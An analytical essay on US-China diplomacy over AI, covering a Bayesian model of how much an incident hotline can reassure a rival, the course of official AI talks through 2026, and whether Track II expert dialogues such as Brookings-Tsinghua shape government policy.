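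If country A thinks an incident is equally likely to have been an attack or an accident, country B may tell it that the incident was an accident. If B would say this 90% of the time whether or not it was true, A learns nothing from the statement. Out of 100 such incidents, 50 would be attacks and 50 accidents, and B would say "accident" after 45 of each, so the chance of an attack stays at 50%.

Now suppose B would still say "accident" after 90% of accidents but only 30% of attacks. With 50 of each, B would say it after 45 accidents and 15 attacks. Of the 60 times A hears the word, 15 follow an attack, so the chance that the incident was an attack falls from 50% to 25%.

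The general rule, from Bayes' theorem, is

odds of attack after the call = odds before the call × (chance B says "accident" after an attack ÷ chance B says it after an accident).

In this formula, distrust raises both the odds that A starts with and A's estimate of how likely B is to lie. If A began by thinking an attack 80% likely, the same assurance from the more honest B would lower that only to about 57%. To get below 50%, A would have to believe that B lies after fewer than 23% of attacks.

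The mutual interest Edelman describes does not solve this problem, and may even add to it. If both countries want to avoid a war, B has a reason to say "accident" even after an attack. A channel can change A's mind about the cause of an incident only if a false assurance would hurt B or if A can check it. Lying would hurt B if B expects to need A's trust again, or if B has to volunteer something an attacker would rather hide, for instance by reporting an escaped agent before A has noticed the damage. A can check an assurance when B provides details to compare with A's own records, such as when the agent started running and which accounts it used. A careful attacker could prepare a cover story, so such details make lying less likely but do not rule it out.

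B's silence is also evidence, because if B does not say "accident" in the second case, the chance of an attack rises to 87.5%. B is silent after 35 attacks and only five accidents. A hotline could therefore make a crisis worse if one side has come to rely on it and the other does not answer. Washington's limited expectations of the Defense Telephone Link may have been fortunate in 2023.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

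Six months after Geneva, in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government trusted the other more by then, so distrust does not prevent every agreement. But this one did not require either side to give up a weapon or open a command center to inspection. Neither can check that the other has complied, so a government that secretly planned to automate its nuclear forces could have made the same statement.

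The official talks on AI then lapsed. In the months after Geneva, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. After Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in reviving the talks and dealt with China mostly over chips.

Alarm, rather than trust, apparently brought the governments back to talks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. In mid-May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, described this as the promised end of a two-year freeze. Bessent listed the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the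 Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington had issued no parallel statement.

Officials did not talk again until September, 28 months after Geneva. According to China's state broadcaster CCTV, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session during a round of trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

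The governments gave AI to the officials who run the economic channels, an unfortunate choice because it makes it easier for either side to trade safety for chips or tariffs. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices that would exclude export controls and include technical experts in both delegations. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels.

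Later that month, Xi visited the White House, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel. This time both announced the result. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the channel and a next round in November, and the White House promised the next exchange "by November". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately pointed out that neither government had explained which incidents would justify a call or what the caller would have to disclose.

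After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese account that had warned of containment, asked for more than the Americans had offered. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed three subjects for the November dialogue: a common scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. The rules would specify which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. Penalties for failing to report would discourage concealment, as the channel needs, but they would also turn a voluntary measure into the kind of binding commitment that R Street warns against. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

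On October 8, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date for the first meeting and referred the question to the responsible department, Beijing Daily reported. But on November 10, Bessent said he expected the summit in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

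On Monday, November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. Trump and Xi met three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. This counts somewhat against the leverage objection, since Beijing had a new grievance about AI and did not cancel the summit. But Xi was hosting Asia-Pacific leaders that week, which made canceling unlikely.

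Back in Washington, Bessent announced a military understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow an AI system to choose individual targets once a person had ordered the operation. The Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, by contrast, expect a person to confirm a target just before the strike.

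No text shows which version the leaders meant. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. Thorbecke wrote in December that China's account included only the general principle that AI should stay "always under human control". The 2024 nuclear statement was impossible to verify, but both governments had at least endorsed the same idea. Outsiders have only Bessent's word that China agreed to anything about military AI in Shenzhen.

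It is not clear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. On November 24, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still described it as set for that month, and the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions the leaders' understanding but no separate meeting of officials. The answer matters to the leverage objection because AI talks are as fragile as the climate talks were in 2022 if Beijing put the session off over the new chip controls, but the dialogue has survived a dispute of the kind that dominated Geneva if officials met regardless. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

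## The objection that unofficial talks change nothing

Even if the two governments gain from talking to each other, scholars and retired officials may add nothing. Ryan Hass said on the Brookings podcast that he has met this skepticism inside government and since leaving it. On the skeptical view, Washington and Beijing would have reached the same agreements at the same time even if the Brookings–Tsinghua experts had stopped meeting after the first round. A related worry is that such meetings do harm, because experts may tell a rival something useful.

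### Who the experts speak for

At the Brookings event in January 2025, a journalist asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI were alike and how they differed. Jacquelyn Schneider was the only panelist to answer, and she began by saying that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. The experts had been meeting about military AI for five years. They could agree that a person should confirm every target, but no officer on either side would have to change anything as a result.

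Chinese experts have less room than Americans to depart from their government's positions, but they do not all say the same thing. At the same event they differed over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to it. Dong Ting said many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years, and Xiao described the debate in China as fierce. This disagreement was about technology and was probably safe to voice, and none of the three took up the question about military policy.

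Concordia AI writes in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the views of experts like Xiao are not official policy but "help shape the domestic debate". That is plausible, but scholars can shape a debate among themselves without reaching decision-makers.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings center that Hass directs, emphasized those decision-makers in October 2026. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that official talks matter because they come with a "green light from the top in China". His remark supports the skeptics, because if Chinese institutions engage seriously only once the leadership approves, years of expert meetings cannot replace that approval. However, China Daily is a state newspaper, and Chan was recommending official talks, not dismissing unofficial ones.

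### What experts might give away

Shortly before the Geneva meeting, *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examined the possible harm from unofficial talks. Guest and Williams, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, favor well-chosen talks. They distinguish two risks. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge that helps a rival build AI with offensive or dual (civilian and military) uses. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how capable a country's AI is when its government would rather keep that secret.

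Well-meaning experts could give a rival useful technology or reveal secrets. One common safety method, training a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes the model easier to steer. That makes it safer, but also more useful to whoever is steering it, including an army. An expert can also reveal a secret indirectly. If she mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, her listeners may infer that the models have it or soon will. If she admits that the AI in her country's power grid is fragile, they learn where to attack.

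Guest and Williams also point out that a rival who becomes more certain about a country's military AI may act more boldly. This complicates Xiao's expectation that better information will make a crisis less likely. Better information helps officials recognize an accident, but uncertainty about an opponent's strength can deter them from starting a fight.

As a remedy, they propose choosing topics that experts can discuss using public information, such as each country's experience with regulating AI, published safety research, or limits that no developer should cross. For technical exchanges, they recommend safety work that is unlikely to make individual systems more capable, such as research on keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other. Even simple trading algorithms helped cause the "flash crash" in financial markets in 2010. They accept that some discussions would be more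 productive if participants could draw on private information. They also leave aside espionage against the people who attend, which no choice of agenda would prevent.

The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries fit this advice because they draw on definitions and documents that are mostly public. The early memos on how AI systems fail, which Chris Meserole valued most, needed more care. A memo about faults that researchers had already published would be harmless, but one about the faults of a particular American weapon would help the Chinese military defeat it.

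It is hard to believe both that these talks are useless and that they are dangerous. An expert has little to leak unless she knows something secret, and if she does, she probably also knows things that her own officials would like to hear. A critic can hold both views only by assuming that the rival government listens to its experts and the critic's own government does not. That is possible, but the obvious response would be to debrief the participants properly.

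### What the experts offer governments

David Edelman values Track II for the time and deniability it offers. He hopes it contributes better ideas than official talks, though he does not claim it has better access. He compares it to a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity that he took part in. Its members tried to anticipate where policy was going and worked out common understandings, and governments could then adopt some of them or none. The comparison somewhat overstates Track II's likely influence, because those experts came from governments, which therefore had more reason to read their work.

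Deniability is the stronger part of Xiao's case. A professor can start a discussion by suggesting that a person should confirm every target, and both governments can watch how it goes. The same suggestion from an American official would be an offer, and the Chinese side would remember it.

Hass adds that progress in the dialogue has been "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the talks suddenly become more productive. This may accurately describe seven years of meetings, but it makes failure hard to recognize, because a dialogue that will never produce anything looks the same for several rounds as one that is about to.

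Xiao relies on what she calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist safety groups have much of the newest knowledge about AI risks, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. Experts therefore need regular ways to reach policymakers. Asia Society used the same phrase three months earlier and described the gap in detail. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it depends on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. China has no agency with clear power to evaluate the risks of its most advanced models.

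The gap may have hurt the Geneva talks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that Foreign Ministry officials led the Chinese delegation. Asia Society faults both governments for relying on generalists and considers this the main reason the channel did not survive the change of US president. According to other accounts, the Americans brought technical experts, so the criticism of the Chinese side is better supported.

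The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue fills only part of this gap. Most of its known members study international relations, law or war, or have served in government or the military, and few build AI models. Xiao seems to see a need for other expertise. In May 2026 she invited Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute and two academics onto her podcast, and CISS lists a segment on what industry's first-hand experience can add to Track II. But in her September article she concedes that the main obstacles to cooperation are political. If she is right, better technical advice will help only once leaders want an agreement.

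The skeptics' question also came up on the podcast: "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" In its introduction to the episode, CISS suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. Xiao and Zhu argued similarly in 2024 that unofficial talks can maintain communication when official diplomacy is not going smoothly. The experts did keep meeting through the years when the governments held no talks on AI. It is less clear how much the meetings would have helped in an emergency, because a scholar in Beijing can pass on a message from Washington only if she can reach someone in power who trusts her.

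Xiao made a more testable claim in January 2025, when she said that experts should prepare the ground while governments were not ready to talk. If experts did this, some of their work should appear in what the governments later agreed to.

### Did the governments use their work?

The best candidate for a policy that unofficial talks influenced is human control of nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Hass and Colin Kahl reported in a Brookings paper that the two teams had reached a common understanding on it. Seven months later, Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima. Kahl told the audience in January 2025 that the team was "proud" the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not say that the team had caused them to.

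The rest of the April paper matches the later record less closely.

| Subject | What the experts had agreed or suggested by April 2024 | What the governments had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Agreed that people must control the final decision | Affirmed the principle in November 2024 |
| AI-enabled weapons | Agreed on human oversight or control, and on respect for the laws of war | No joint text, only Scott Bessent's account of an understanding reached in Shenzhen |
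| AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, and dangerous pathogens | Suggested both as subjects for official talks | Set up a dialogue on AI risks, with no published rules on either subject |
| Faked videos | Suggested finding channels to clarify intentions, and discussing labels for AI-generated content | Agreed on a channel for AI incidents, without explaining which incidents it would cover |

The experts discussed each subject before the governments did, which is necessary for influence but does not prove it. Most of these subjects were obvious. Anyone listing AI dangers in 2024 would probably have included cyberattacks and pathogens, and two governments reading the same news could have arrived at them without the experts' help.

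The nuclear principle is more specific, but Washington already held it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the American experts did not need to persuade their own government. If the dialogue made a difference, it did so by helping to persuade Beijing or by showing Washington that Beijing might agree.

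Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, offered a bolder explanation at the January event. He said the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is almost certainly wrong, because the first two glossaries came out only after the experts had announced their agreement on the principle, and neither was a common one.

The talks could more believably influence governments through the official observers and summary reports that Xiao and Zhu mention, though they do not name the departments that received the reports or describe how anyone responded. Stronger evidence would be a draft that passed from the experts to a ministry and reappeared in an official text, or an official's account of changing a position after reading a report. Examples of participants who later joined a government and took the ideas with them would also help. Kahl, by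 contrast, led the American team after leaving the Pentagon.

Even evidence that experts had influenced Beijing might not show that this dialogue was responsible. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs has taken part in a separate Track II dialogue on AI. Its delegation to the third meeting, in February 2025, included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025). In August 2026, Chinese officials joined American participants in Beijing for another series of talks that covered AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). An official who heard the same idea from all three groups might not know which had convinced him.

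A government that values Track II talks because it can disown the results has little reason to announce that it used them. The thin public record is therefore weak evidence that the experts had no influence, but supporters of the talks cannot treat the secrecy as evidence of influence.

### The earlier nuclear talks

An older set of talks, on nuclear weapons, has left a fuller record. From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts met regularly, usually in Beijing or Hawaii. The dialogue was Track 1.5, meaning that serving officials and officers joined the experts in a private capacity. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) reviewed it in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. Both had taken part, and Santoro had helped organize it. A Pentagon agency had paid for almost all of the dialogue and sponsored their review. Their account of its failures is more convincing because they had some reason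 to defend it.

The dialogue failed to achieve the main American aim, which was to prepare the way for official nuclear talks. China's leaders thought that, as the weaker nuclear power, they would be pressed to reveal too much. The two countries committed to official talks at a presidential summit in 2006, but the talks never took place. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants in the dialogue openly supported official talks, but one admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us".

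The dialogue may even have made official talks less likely. After the Americans repeatedly requested official talks, the Chinese side began to argue that they were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were already regular and successful. In 2010 Washington tried to give Beijing a reason to talk officially by offering a detailed briefing on its new nuclear policy only through official channels. Beijing declined, and Santoro and Gromoll think it was confident of getting the information elsewhere. The Americans suspended the dialogue in 2019, after China failed to host its rounds in 2018 and 2019 and sent less senior people to Hawaii.

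The participants did learn a lot from one another. It took them four or five years to sort out basic terms. The Chinese participants heard "deterrence" as something close to blackmail, so they were alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. They came to the early meetings with prepared talking points, but by the late 2000s they were disagreeing with each other in front of the Americans. Officers from China's missile forces stayed away at first, then sat silently along the wall, and eventually came to the table and presented papers.

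The talks also illustrate Xiao's claim that China's diplomats tend to want trust before cooperation. Santoro and Gromoll recall that the Chinese wanted more trust before they would be open about their nuclear forces, while the Americans expected openness to create trust. Over time, some Chinese participants became more willing to consider inspections under a narrow agreement, though this did not become Chinese policy.

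The Americans disclosed more information than they received, but most of what they disclosed was already public. In return they got information about Chinese thinking that they could hardly find anywhere else. Santoro and Gromoll conclude that both sides gained, but an understanding among experts is worth much less if the experts don't pass it on.

Li (2011) is more positive about nuclear exchanges in general, and thinks they proved their importance during the 1994–1996 negotiations on the nuclear test ban treaty. But he counts official negotiations and unofficial meetings together, so his example does not show what the unofficial ones contributed. More recently, experts have had little success in setting the leaders' agenda. Participants in one set of nuclear talks hoped Trump and Xi would discuss the subject, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin*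 (2026), but the two concentrated on economics when they met in October 2025.

One important difference from the nuclear case is that Beijing has agreed to official talks on AI. The nuclear history is more relevant to military AI, which Xiao and Zhu expected to remain mostly a subject for experts. If Washington asks for talks between the two militaries, Beijing could again reply that experts are already handling the matter.

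Santoro later concluded in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that unofficial talks should work toward an official dialogue and then support it, rather than be "sideshows" or "substitutes". For the Brookings–Tsinghua teams, that would mean pressing their governments to discuss the questions on which the teams' definitions differ, such as whether a person must confirm a target just before a strike.
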